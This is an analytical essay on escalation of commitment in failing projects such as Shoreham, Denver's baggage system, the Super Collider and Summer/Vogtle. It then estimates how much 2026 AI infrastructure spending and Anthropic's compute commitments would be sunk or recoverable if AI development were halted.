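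Millstone is good evidence that Shoreham's basic design could work, but a reactor that came first in the world is hardly typical. The comparison is weaker evidence about what went wrong. Shoreham's estimated cost had already risen from $217 million to $560 million by 1973, before the first residents' protest against its construction, which the Global Nonviolent Action Database dates to 1976. However, *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018), a history published by the American Nuclear Society, traces organised resistance to nuclear plants back to about 1962, especially around New York City.

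By 1989 the company had already spent the $5.6 billion, so that sum was no reason to open the plant. The settlement made customers repay $4.2 billion of it even though the plant would not run. Closing Shoreham meant giving up the value of the electricity it would have produced, minus the cost of running it.

At 60% of capacity, the plant would have produced about 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent saved per kilowatt-hour, compared with the power it replaced, would have been worth about $43 million a year. The saving might have been several cents if the alternative was burning expensive oil, or close to nothing if the reactor had needed frequent repairs.

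LILCO reported paying $965 million to close, dismantle and hold the property, but that overstates the cost of the decision. About $418 million of it was local taxes and payments in lieu of taxes, which moved money from electricity customers to local governments without using resources. Most of the dismantling would eventually have been necessary anyway, because the August 1985 test had already contaminated the plant.

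Shoreham had almost no other use. By April 1995 LIPA had sold only about $873,000 of the plant's equipment. A consultant estimated that converting the plant to burn gas would cost over $215 million and save customers between $247 million and $799 million by 2013, but LIPA shelved the idea after LILCO and the State Energy Office said that the island needed no new capacity until at least 2005. Their assessment weakens the claim that Long Island needed Shoreham's output to avoid shortages, although the reactor could still have saved fuel at older plants.

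Residents had to weigh any saving against the risk of an accident. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million a year, which the savings from a cheap source of power could easily outweigh. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $100 million a year, which the savings probably couldn't outweigh. The NRC had judged the risk acceptable and the county had not, and the people living nearby would have suffered most if the NRC was wrong.

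On cost alone, closing a finished, licensed reactor in 1989 may well have been a mistake if it would have run as reliably as its supporters believed. The case for closing it was much stronger before August 1985, when the reactor was not yet contaminated and the state could have offered LILCO a similar deal for less money.

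## What gets failing projects stopped

LILCO gave up Shoreham once New York State agreed to let it recover most of the cost. Few failing projects can expect such an offer, but they can be stopped in cheaper ways, such as setting targets in advance or giving the decision to someone new. Researchers have tested both in experiments and have studied changes of decision-maker in banks. For very large projects, the evidence comes from case histories.

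### Six techniques in the laboratory

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared six ways of making people more willing to abandon a losing investment. Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the techniques and results in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What the experimenters did | Did people invest less after bad news? |
|---|---|
| Had them set minimum targets, with a change of policy if the project missed them | Yes |
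| Said they would be judged on how they made the decision | Yes |
| Made a bad result less threatening to their self-image and reputation | Yes |
| Had them list the pros and cons of each option | No |
| Said their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No clear reduction |
| Said they would be judged on how the first investment turned out | No, they invested more |

A minimum target set in advance makes poor results harder to excuse. If a company expects 50,000 subscribers in the first year and writes down that it will stop the project below 20,000, managers who want to continue with only 15,000 must explain why that is acceptable. Without the target, they could probably find something encouraging in the figure. Some AI companies' safety rules rely on the same idea.

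The 1992 result for judging people on how they decide failed to replicate in 2021, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no effect when they followed the original procedure closely, and none when they used more participants and stronger instructions. They did not retest the minimum targets or the reduced threat, so the 1992 results for those two techniques have been neither confirmed nor overturned.

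In 1997, William Boulding and colleagues tested five procedures on decisions about failing new products. According to Pala and colleagues, the most effective were handing the decision to someone else and committing people in advance to a stopping rule that others had set. Better information did not help, because managers distorted it to justify carrying on.

Other experiments suggest more strongly that information can help. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, cites a 1984 study by Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf in which escalation was not a problem when people had clear financial figures. In an experiment by Pala and colleagues, business students supported a supermarket's discount strategy, learned that it was doing badly, and chose how much more to invest, up to €1 million. Students with no help invested €624,000 on average. Those who received a diagram of how prices,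 profits and other factors affected one another invested €433,000, and those who received a plain list of the factors invested €489,000. The difference between the diagram and the list could easily be chance, and the results cover only 116 of the 168 students who took part. Information may help most when it is simple and hard to reinterpret, but half-finished technology projects seldom provide information like that.

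### Separating the first decision from later ones

In 1987 Staw and Ross advised companies to replace managers partway through a project, or to have different people make the first decision and the later ones. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested this advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Each imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million order. The division had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. The manager could stop, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. Continuing meant an average loss of $80,000, compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping.

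Half the managers read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision had shown good judgement, and others read that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table gives the number who chose to continue.

| | Feedback: good judgement | Feedback: poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the first decision | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
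| Inherited the decision | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 30 of the 60 responsible managers continued, as did 26 of the 58 newcomers, so changing the decision-maker made almost no difference by itself. Feedback mattered only for the responsible managers, who continued more than twice as often after a kind assessment as after a harsh one. Simonson and Staw found the opposite, that making failure less threatening reduced escalation.

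The two results may not conflict. Dunegan and colleagues changed the wording of the options along with the feedback, telling one group that stopping would "save" $40,000 and the other that it would mean accepting a loss of $60,000. Either change could have produced the difference. The participants' careers were also not at risk, whereas a real manager who expects harsh treatment may keep the bad news private, as the managers did in Kanodia and colleagues' model.

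Another question in the same experiment gives better support for separating the decisions. The researchers asked each manager for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the last $40,000. The break-even answer is 40%, because a 40% chance of recovering $100,000 is worth $40,000. Newcomers answered about 40% on average, whichever feedback they had read. Responsible managers averaged 29% after kind feedback, which is too low, and 49% after harsh feedback, which is high enough to stop some projects worth finishing. Individual answers varied widely, though, and nearly half the newcomers still took the 20% gamble.

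### What happened when banks tried it

Banks are a good place to test the idea outside the laboratory because they have to record their failures as loan write-offs. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted that a bank would set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict turnover, which counts against the idea that banks were simply firing managers whose loans had gone wrong.

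However, a new executive has a reason to write off loans quickly whether or not they are hopeless. People will blame the losses on the previous management, and any loan that later recovers will look like the new executive's achievement. The study shows that newcomers are readier to admit losses, but not how many of the loans they wrote off deserved another chance.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on commitment* that closer monitoring and replacement of the people making commercial loans each reduced escalation. But some lenders avoided these interventions by resisting any downgrade of a borrower's risk rating, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers.

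Suppose a bank has 100 weakening loans and gives a loan to a new officer whenever its rating is lowered, which saves an average of $50,000 per loan. If officers report every loan honestly, the bank saves $5 million. If they hide 20 loans and each loses an extra $200,000 because of it, the bank saves $4 million on the other 80 but loses $4 million on the hidden ones, so the rule saves nothing overall. The bank can prevent this by having someone other than the loan officer assign the ratings.

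### Denver's baggage system

In 1989 Denver planned a new airport, later designed around an automated baggage system with computer-guided carts. In tests in 1994, the carts jammed and damaged luggage. The rest of the airport was nearly ready, and each day's delay cost about $1 million. Zulkey (2023) recounts in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* that the airport opened in 1995, a year and a half late, and cost three times its original budget.

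Mark Keil and Ramiro Montealegre studied Denver to learn how organisations escape from failing projects. Their paper *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes four stages: recognising the problem, re-examining the earlier course, searching for an alternative and exiting. In Denver, the failed tests made the problem impossible to hide. The city brought in outside consultants, and in August 1994 the mayor, Wellington Webb, ordered a conventional backup system of tugs and carts for about $50 million. With delay costing $1 million a day, the backup would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by seven or eight weeks.

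Calling it a backup also meant the mayor didn't have to declare the automated system a failure. The airport opened with a much reduced version of that system, which United Airlines used until 2005. Keil and Montealegre count both outright cancellation and a change of direction like this as de-escalation. That is reasonable, but it means their recommendations are partly about rescuing projects.

Denver had a cheap, proven alternative and an obvious cost of waiting, which many projects lack. California's child-support computer system had neither advantage to the same degree. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 1992 for $75.5 million and was to finish in three years. By 1995 the system was still unfinished and the estimate had reached $260 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The state did not cancel it until 1997.

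Estimates of how common escalation is depend on whom researchers ask. *De-Escalating IT Projects* cites a finding by Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai that 30–40% of information technology projects escalate to some degree. In *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (1999), Keil and Robey interviewed 42 auditors about how such projects had recovered and found no factor that always worked.

### The Super Collider

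The Superconducting Super Collider was a plan to smash protons together in a 54-mile underground ring in Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987, at an estimated $4.4 billion. The estimate rose to $8.25 billion by 1991 and about $11 billion by 1993, when the project had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly 14 miles of tunnel.

The House of Representatives voted to end the funding in June 1992, but the Senate restored it. A year later the House voted against the project again, by 280 to 150, and the Senate again supported it. In October 1993 the House refused to give way, and Congress set aside $640 million to shut the project down. Finishing would have cost about $9 billion more, so stopping saved more than $8 billion, several times the sunk cost. Federal and Texas taxpayers lost the money already spent, and about 2,000 people lost their jobs.

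Congress had two advantages over LILCO's board. It had to approve new money every year, so the collider would stop unless both chambers agreed to continue. Once the government had chosen a site in Texas, most members had no local jobs or personal reputation at stake. New members joined the House after the 1992 election, but the first vote against the collider came earlier, so turnover can't be the whole explanation.

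An annual vote does not always stop an expensive project. The day before the House voted 280 to 150 against the collider, it kept NASA's space station by one vote, 216 to 215. The station had already cost far more than the collider, but its survival is weak evidence for the sunk-cost effect because it also had contractors in many more states and signed agreements with Europe, Japan and Canada. As with Concorde, foreign partners may have made leaving more expensive.

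Whether Congress was right to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider depends on how valuable its discoveries would have been. In 2012, physicists found the Higgs boson, one of the particles the collider was meant to look for, at a European machine designed for about a third of the collider's energy.

### Summer and Vogtle

In March 2017 Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy while building four reactors of its AP1000 design, two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia. Construction was less than half done at both sites. Westinghouse's contracts had protected the owners from many of the cost overruns, but after the bankruptcy the owners had to decide whether to pay for the remaining work themselves.

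| | V.C. Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | about $10 billion | about $14 billion |
| Who decided in 2017 | The two owners, who abandoned it in July | The owners, who proposed continuing, and the state regulator, which agreed in December |
| Who bore the cost | Customers and shareholders, with about $2 billion from Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba | Customers and shareholders, with almost $4 billion from Toshiba |
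| Result | About $9 billion spent and no electricity | About $35 billion spent, and both reactors running since April 2024 |

The state-owned utility Santee Cooper held 45% of the Summer nuclear project. Its board voted to stop, and the other owner, South Carolina Electric & Gas, gave up the same day because it could not afford to go on alone. Britain had also wanted to leave Concorde, but it was bound by a treaty with France. Summer's owners had no such treaty, so one partner's withdrawal was enough to end the project.

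Vogtle's smaller owners nearly withdrew in 2018, after another rise in cost. They stayed when Georgia Power, the largest owner, agreed to pay a greater share of any further overruns. Georgia Power belonged to a much larger group than its counterpart in South Carolina, and the federal government eventually guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for Vogtle. The difference between the two outcomes therefore depended a good deal on who could afford to continue, and it isn't evidence that one group of managers was more rational.

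Customers paid for the reactors in both states. A 2007 South Carolina law let the private utility charge them during construction, and continue charging them if it abandoned the reactors, provided it had spent the money prudently. This made it cheaper for the company to stop, as the Shoreham settlement had for LILCO, but also cheaper to continue in the early years. In Georgia, the regulator let Georgia Power recover about $7.6 billion from customers and left shareholders to cover more than $2 billion.

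In early 2016 the engineering company Bechtel told Summer's owners that their schedule was unrealistic, but the owners kept the report to themselves, and the public did not see it until after the cancellation. A bankruptcy a year later, which they could not hide, led them to stop the project. Kevin Marsh, the chief executive of the private utility's parent company, later went to prison for misleading people about the project's progress.

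Vogtle's expected total cost was about $25 billion in late 2017 and rose by another 40%, which suggests that the fear of further overruns at Summer was justified. But Summer may still be revived. Santee Cooper looked for a buyer in 2025, when utilities expected much higher demand for electricity, and that October it chose the investment firm Brookfield to negotiate over completing the reactors. A revival would show that the concrete and equipment kept some salvage value, and that stopping a project need not be permanent. It wouldn't prove that stopping in 2017 was wrong, because the price of power and the available money have changed.

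### The projects that nobody studies

Cases like Shoreham and Denver are famous because they went on so long. People rarely write books about projects that a company sensibly cancels after six months or that recover quietly after a bad year, which distorts what we can learn from the famous cases.

Suppose the managers of 100 projects receive the same bad news. They stop 60 projects and continue 40, of which 30 fail expensively and 10 succeed. A researcher who studies only the 30 failures will see only bad outcomes from continuing, although a quarter of the continued projects succeeded. The researcher may also notice that 27 of the 30 had a stubborn and optimistic leader, and blame the leaders, without learning that 9 of the 10 successes had such a leader too. To find out what makes managers continue, the researcher would also need to study the 60 stopped projects.

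Selection bias can also favor continuing, because people remember projects that looked hopeless and then succeeded. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late and at about 14 times its original cost estimate, and has since become the best-known building in Australia. A strict limit on overruns would have stopped it. One such success doesn't justify continuing the next project that is ten years late, but it shows that stopping can be a mistake.

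Most experiments can't detect whether a technique makes people give up too early on promising projects, because they give everyone a failing project and count less investment as an improvement. A technique that made people abandon every project would look like a complete success. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that later escalation differed depending on whether managers had persisted with a failure or given up too early on a promising project. The 49% answer from the harshly criticised managers in Dunegan and colleagues' study also suggests that discouraging persistence can go too far.

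### The means with the best support

Moving the decision to someone who didn't make the original choice has the widest support. It worked in Boulding and colleagues' experiment and in the lending study, and the California banks wrote off more after their managers changed. Chulkov and Barron found that companies close more operations after an unplanned change of chief executive, which is consistent with this. But newcomers in Dunegan and colleagues' experiment gambled almost as often as the people they replaced, which is a reason for caution.

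Stopping rules set in advance worked in two sets of experiments, but there is little evidence from real projects. Lowering the threat of blame has produced contradictory results, and telling people they will be judged on how they decide failed both times researchers tried to replicate it. The cancellations of the Super Collider and Summer suggest that having a separate funder may matter more than any of these techniques, because in both cases someone who was not running the project could stop it by refusing to pay.

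Whoever has the power to stop a project needs evidence that its managers can't withhold. The lenders who protected their borrowers' ratings and the owners who kept Bechtel's report private left the people who might have stopped them with too little evidence to act on.

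## How much AI spending is sunk, committed or reusable

By 1995 the public authority that took over Shoreham had sold less than $1 million of the plant's equipment, so almost all of the $5.6 billion spent on it was sunk. AI companies could recover more, because much of their money buys chips that other companies want to rent. But they have also promised very large future payments, some of which are due even if they never use what they ordered, so the cost of halting depends on both the rental value of the chips and the size of these commitments.

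### What the largest companies are spending

Capital spending is money a company puts into things that last, such as buildings and equipment. Press totals for 2026 range from $720 billion to $828 billion, mainly because they cover different companies.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
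| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total for these four | $720–740 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |
| Total for all five | up to $828 billion |

The lower total comes from EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026), which counts only the four largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) instead adds Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers. The four hyperscalers and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in.

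The companies have promised to spend even more than they are spending now. According to Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*, commitments to future spending have reached $825 billion at Meta and more than $1 trillion at Alphabet. Adding these sums to later years' capital spending would count some of the money twice, because many commitments become capital spending when the companies pay them.

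The same chips can also appear in several companies' accounts. For example, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish a prospectus describing its contracts. The first public version, released on October 26, left the total blank, but reporters had already published their own totals.

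Reuters, which had seen a confidential draft, reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) that the buildout will total at least $518 billion over a decade, and that Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the computing.

| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Mostly not |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
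| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | over $20 billion | Not reported |

The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. By contrast, the xAI row includes an agreement with SpaceX that costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 but that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, however many months remained. A total that includes the contract's full value overstates what Anthropic is bound to pay.

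MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion also combines firm commitments with possible spending on different terms, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases.

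Anthropic filled in the blank on November 2 with an amended total of $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A further amendment on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Both totals are much larger than Reuters' figure, partly because Anthropic had signed more deals since the draft and partly because the payments run until 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the November 2 total also left out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

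Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion, or less than 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. The total is about 48 times the $18.8 billion or so that the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. For a company in this position, committed spending is a much bigger obstacle to stopping than money already spent.

Anthropic could have kept more freedom by renting for shorter periods, but it said the $5.0 billion of computing it bought under short-term commitments in the third quarter cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. It gave this as one of the two main reasons it moved from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so if a safety problem drove them away, Anthropic's income could fall long before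 its bills did.

### What the chips are worth

Chips and servers are the largest part of an AI data centre's cost. Goldman Sachs estimates that the computing equipment costs three to four times as much as the building, according to Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University. He quotes the accounting firm PwC, which describes a data centre as a "chip-replacement subscription with a building wrapped around it".

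Hyperscalers assume that their servers will last five to six years. Kshirsagar thinks this is questionable, and according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on chip rents, some companies consider three years more accurate. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of fraud, saying they were overstating how long their equipment will last to make its yearly cost look smaller.

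If a company buys $12 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, it reports an expense of $2 billion a year. If it spreads the cost over three years, it reports $4 billion a year. It has paid the same cash either way, but the longer schedule makes its pre-tax profit look $2 billion a year higher for the first three years.

The servers' lifetime also affects whether the AI boom can pay for itself. Kshirsagar estimates that American data centres would need $480 billion in 2030 to recover what they had paid for servers, assuming a six-year life, no running costs and no profit. With his spending figures and a three-year life, they would need about $610 billion. That is more than the $540 billion that AI would add to the American economy that year in the lowest of three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute. In the middle scenario, AI adds $2.8 trillion, and either sum looks affordable.

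Rents are better evidence of a chip's value than accounting rules, because they measure what customers will pay for an old chip now. Rents for the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to the data company Silicon Data. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for the same chip from $3.85 to $4.50, effective October 1, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

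The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures in October that also show chip rents rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives increases of 143% and 54% from the same data. The firm invests in AI companies and benefits if people believe that chips hold their value. But Silicon Data also found a rise, so rents probably did increase, though it is unclear by how much.

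Evidence from sales is much thinner. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, quotes one H100 server at 3.4 million yuan, when the highest rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month. Anyone who paid that price would be counting on more than three further years of use, because recovering it would take 40 months of rent, even before electricity costs. SMM warns that a single quote can't represent the market. China is also an unusual place to sell these chips, because the United States has restricted exports of them.

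The rents are evidence against Burry's accusation, but they come from a year of shortage. In the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% from their January level and recovered only after demand for AI services grew in the spring. Old chips are valuable when customers can't get enough new ones. A halt that reduced demand would remove that advantage, so the rents of 2026 are a poor guide to what the chips would be worth afterwards.

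Some chips would also be harder to lease again than others. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, are riskier than Nvidia's if the owner has to find a new tenant, because fewer customers can use them (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, 2026). Anthropic leases many of its TPUs through Broadcom.

### Buildings, power, contracts, models and staff

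A data-centre building should outlast several generations of chips. The construction cost is sunk, but another company that wants computing there can move in. The data-centre company TeraWulf signed a twenty-year lease on a campus in Kentucky with a capacity of about 401 megawatts. The lease is a sign of demand for sites with power, but it doesn't prove that another tenant would take the site in a slump. Kshirsagar compares data centres to American canals, which states borrowed heavily to build and railways soon made obsolete.

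*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond which found that demand eventually caught up with the networks from the late-1990s telecoms boom, although many of the companies that built them went bankrupt. Assets can therefore remain useful to society after their first owners fail.

Power connections are also tied to their site. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. If Anthropic left a site, a connection that took years to obtain would still make it more attractive to another data centre or a factory. Generators are easier to move. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this.

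A lease or purchase contract has resale value only if the company can transfer it to somebody else, which depends on the contract's terms. If rents have fallen, the company would probably have to offer a discount. But a company that agreed to pay $2 an hour for chips that now rent for $3 holds a valuable contract, and the owner might gladly take the chips back.

A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to store. All the money spent training it is sunk, but running it can remain very profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A model's commercial life may be short, because developers keep releasing replacements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Existing models would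 earn money for longer if the whole industry stopped training better ones.

Staff costs are mostly avoidable, since a company can stop paying salaries after a notice period. Staff can also move to other work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. If people leave during a long halt, the company may find it hard to rebuild the team, because they take their knowledge of the unfinished work with them.

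### What each kind of halt would strand

Halting one training run would leave little computing capacity idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own use of Claude, while serving paying customers took at most 27%. Anthropic said its customers wanted more computing than it could supply. It could therefore move chips from training to serving customers and earn money from them immediately.

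Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. Additional customers would probably be worth less than the average, and Anthropic also pays a share to partners who sell its models. But the company has to pay for most of its computing either way, so almost any extra income would be a gain. A pause in training might raise a company's profits for a few months, but the company would give up its next model, which is a serious loss if its competitors keep training theirs.

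If a company halted the release of one model, its chips could also keep running the older models. The company would lose only the extra money the new model would have earned. If a government banned the deployment of all advanced models, however, the chips would have no AI service to run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could rent them out for ordinary cloud computing, though probably for much less. Meta has no public cloud business, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), so it would first have to find customers.

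Anthropic would have to keep paying for computing it couldn't use. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, and it expected to raise about $84.6 billion by selling shares. Together these would be about three times the $70.7 billion due in the following year. But the payments will grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. At that rate, the money would last little more than two years. Banks might also withdraw their credit when they learned of the ban.

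Halting the construction of a data centre costs least before the chips arrive. Suppose a project would cost $10 billion, with $2 billion for the building and $8 billion for the chips. If the company stopped once the building was finished, it would have sunk $2 billion, and it could still avoid spending the other $8 billion on this project if it could cancel the chip order or send the chips to another site. If it could do neither, stopping would save almost nothing.

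In all three cases, someone else can use what the company gives up. If the whole industry halted development, there would be many fewer potential users.

### One seller or every seller

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) that when a company has to sell specialised equipment, the buyers who can make the best use of it are usually its competitors. If the whole industry is in trouble, they are short of money too, so the equipment goes to outsiders who have less use for it, and the price can fall far below what the equipment would earn in its best use.

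In a hypothetical example, a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, so after one year it carries them on its books at $8 billion.

| | One company sells | Every company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Value after one year's write-down | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Share of that value buyers will pay | 70% | 20% |
| Amount recovered | $5.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Sunk, out of the original $10 billion | $4.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

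The chips and past spending are the same in both columns, but the sunk cost is nearly twice as large in the second. At these prices, an AI company's sunk cost depends on what its rivals do next.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the four hyperscalers' spending could be sunk. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 67% of American spending on data-centre infrastructure goes on computing. If that share holds for the $740 billion they plan to spend in 2026, they will buy about $500 billion of chips and servers. After a year, the sunk part would be about $220 billion if one company's price applied and $420 billion if the industry's did. These figures are slightly too high for AI alone, because some of the spending is unrelated to it.

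A low resale price can also make continuing the better choice. Suppose the chips would earn the company $3 billion over the rest of their lives, after all avoidable costs. If it could sell them for $5.6 billion, it should sell. If everyone were selling and it could get only $1.6 billion, it should keep them, as long as it is still allowed to use them. A company with no sunk-cost bias might therefore be willing to leave the business early but not at the same time as everyone else.

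How far prices would fall depends on what the halt allows. If every developer stopped training but could still run its existing models, the chips would move to inference. Suppose the whole industry, like Anthropic, used roughly a quarter of its computing to serve customers. Moving all the rest to inference would give customers three or four times as much as before, and rents would have to fall until customers wanted that much. This would probably be painful for the chips' owners, but much less so than a ban that left the chips with no AI work.

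Who would bear the loss depends on guarantees. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed to pay, Broadcom would cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount still owed. If $8 billion were still owed, the guaranteed amount would be $5.8 billion. Broadcom would then pay $0.2 billion if the equipment sold for $5.6 billion, or $4.2 billion if it sold for $1.6 billion. The lenders would lose $2.2 billion in both cases.

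The guarantee protects the lenders well if only Anthropic gets into trouble. In an industry-wide halt, though, Broadcom would owe the most just as its own customers stopped buying chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, similarly argues that supplier guarantees may lower the risk for individual lenders but concentrate it in the wider financial system.

If chips sell at a low price after an industry-wide halt, the fall in price isn't entirely a loss to society. Whoever buys them at a fifth of their value gets cheap computing, and a hospital or university might use it well. Society loses the difference between what the chips would have produced and what they produce after the sale, minus any harm that the halt prevents. Shareholders and lenders would still bear the whole fall in price, so they have good reason to oppose a halt even when it is worthwhile for society.

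### The market fall of October and November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, investors began to doubt that AI spending would be profitable. CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* dates the start of the sell-off in AI infrastructure shares to October 14. At the end of the month, Alphabet reported disappointing search revenue and a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, meaning that its operations brought in less cash than it invested. Its shares fell 13%, the largest one-day fall in its history. On October 30 the Nasdaq 100, an index made up largely of technology companies, fell 3.5%, and its members lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

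The worst week came in mid-November, when the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Anthropic's shares, which it had sold at $83, were trading well below that within days, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

Doubts about AI were only part of the reason for the fall. Interest rates were rising, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a personal scandal before the board reinstated him. Investors also worried that the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would bring tougher AI rules and more obstacles to building data centres. The fall was a warning that the spending might not earn enough, not evidence that the models were more dangerous, and it came while most of the money was still unspent.

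*Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep spending heavily when they announced their results in late October. Microsoft cut its spending forecast from about $190 billion to about $170 billion, but Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, and Alphabet said its spending would rise significantly again in 2027. To pay for this, Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

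These forecasts came before the steepest part of the fall, and the companies don't normally issue new ones until late January. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers thought at least one hyperscaler would announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, describes analysts reducing their forecasts while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. J.P. Morgan still expected AI capital spending to nearly double in 2027, to almost $1.4 trillion, with much slower growth from 2028.

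Persisting after a fall in share prices isn't necessarily escalation of commitment, because the companies had other information, much of it good. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, Amazon's had grown by more than a third, and none of the 180 executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. Old chips were also renting for more than they had in January. Given these figures, a board that ignored past spending could reasonably have continued. Keeping the same plans would be much harder to defend if rents and cloud revenue fell.

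### Does debt make a halt costlier?

Borrowing doesn't by itself make stopping a project a worse choice. A company that borrowed $10 billion to buy chips owes that money whether or not it uses them, so the repayment, like past spending, cancels out when comparing stopping with continuing. Debt matters when stopping cuts the company's income so much that it can't pay on time.

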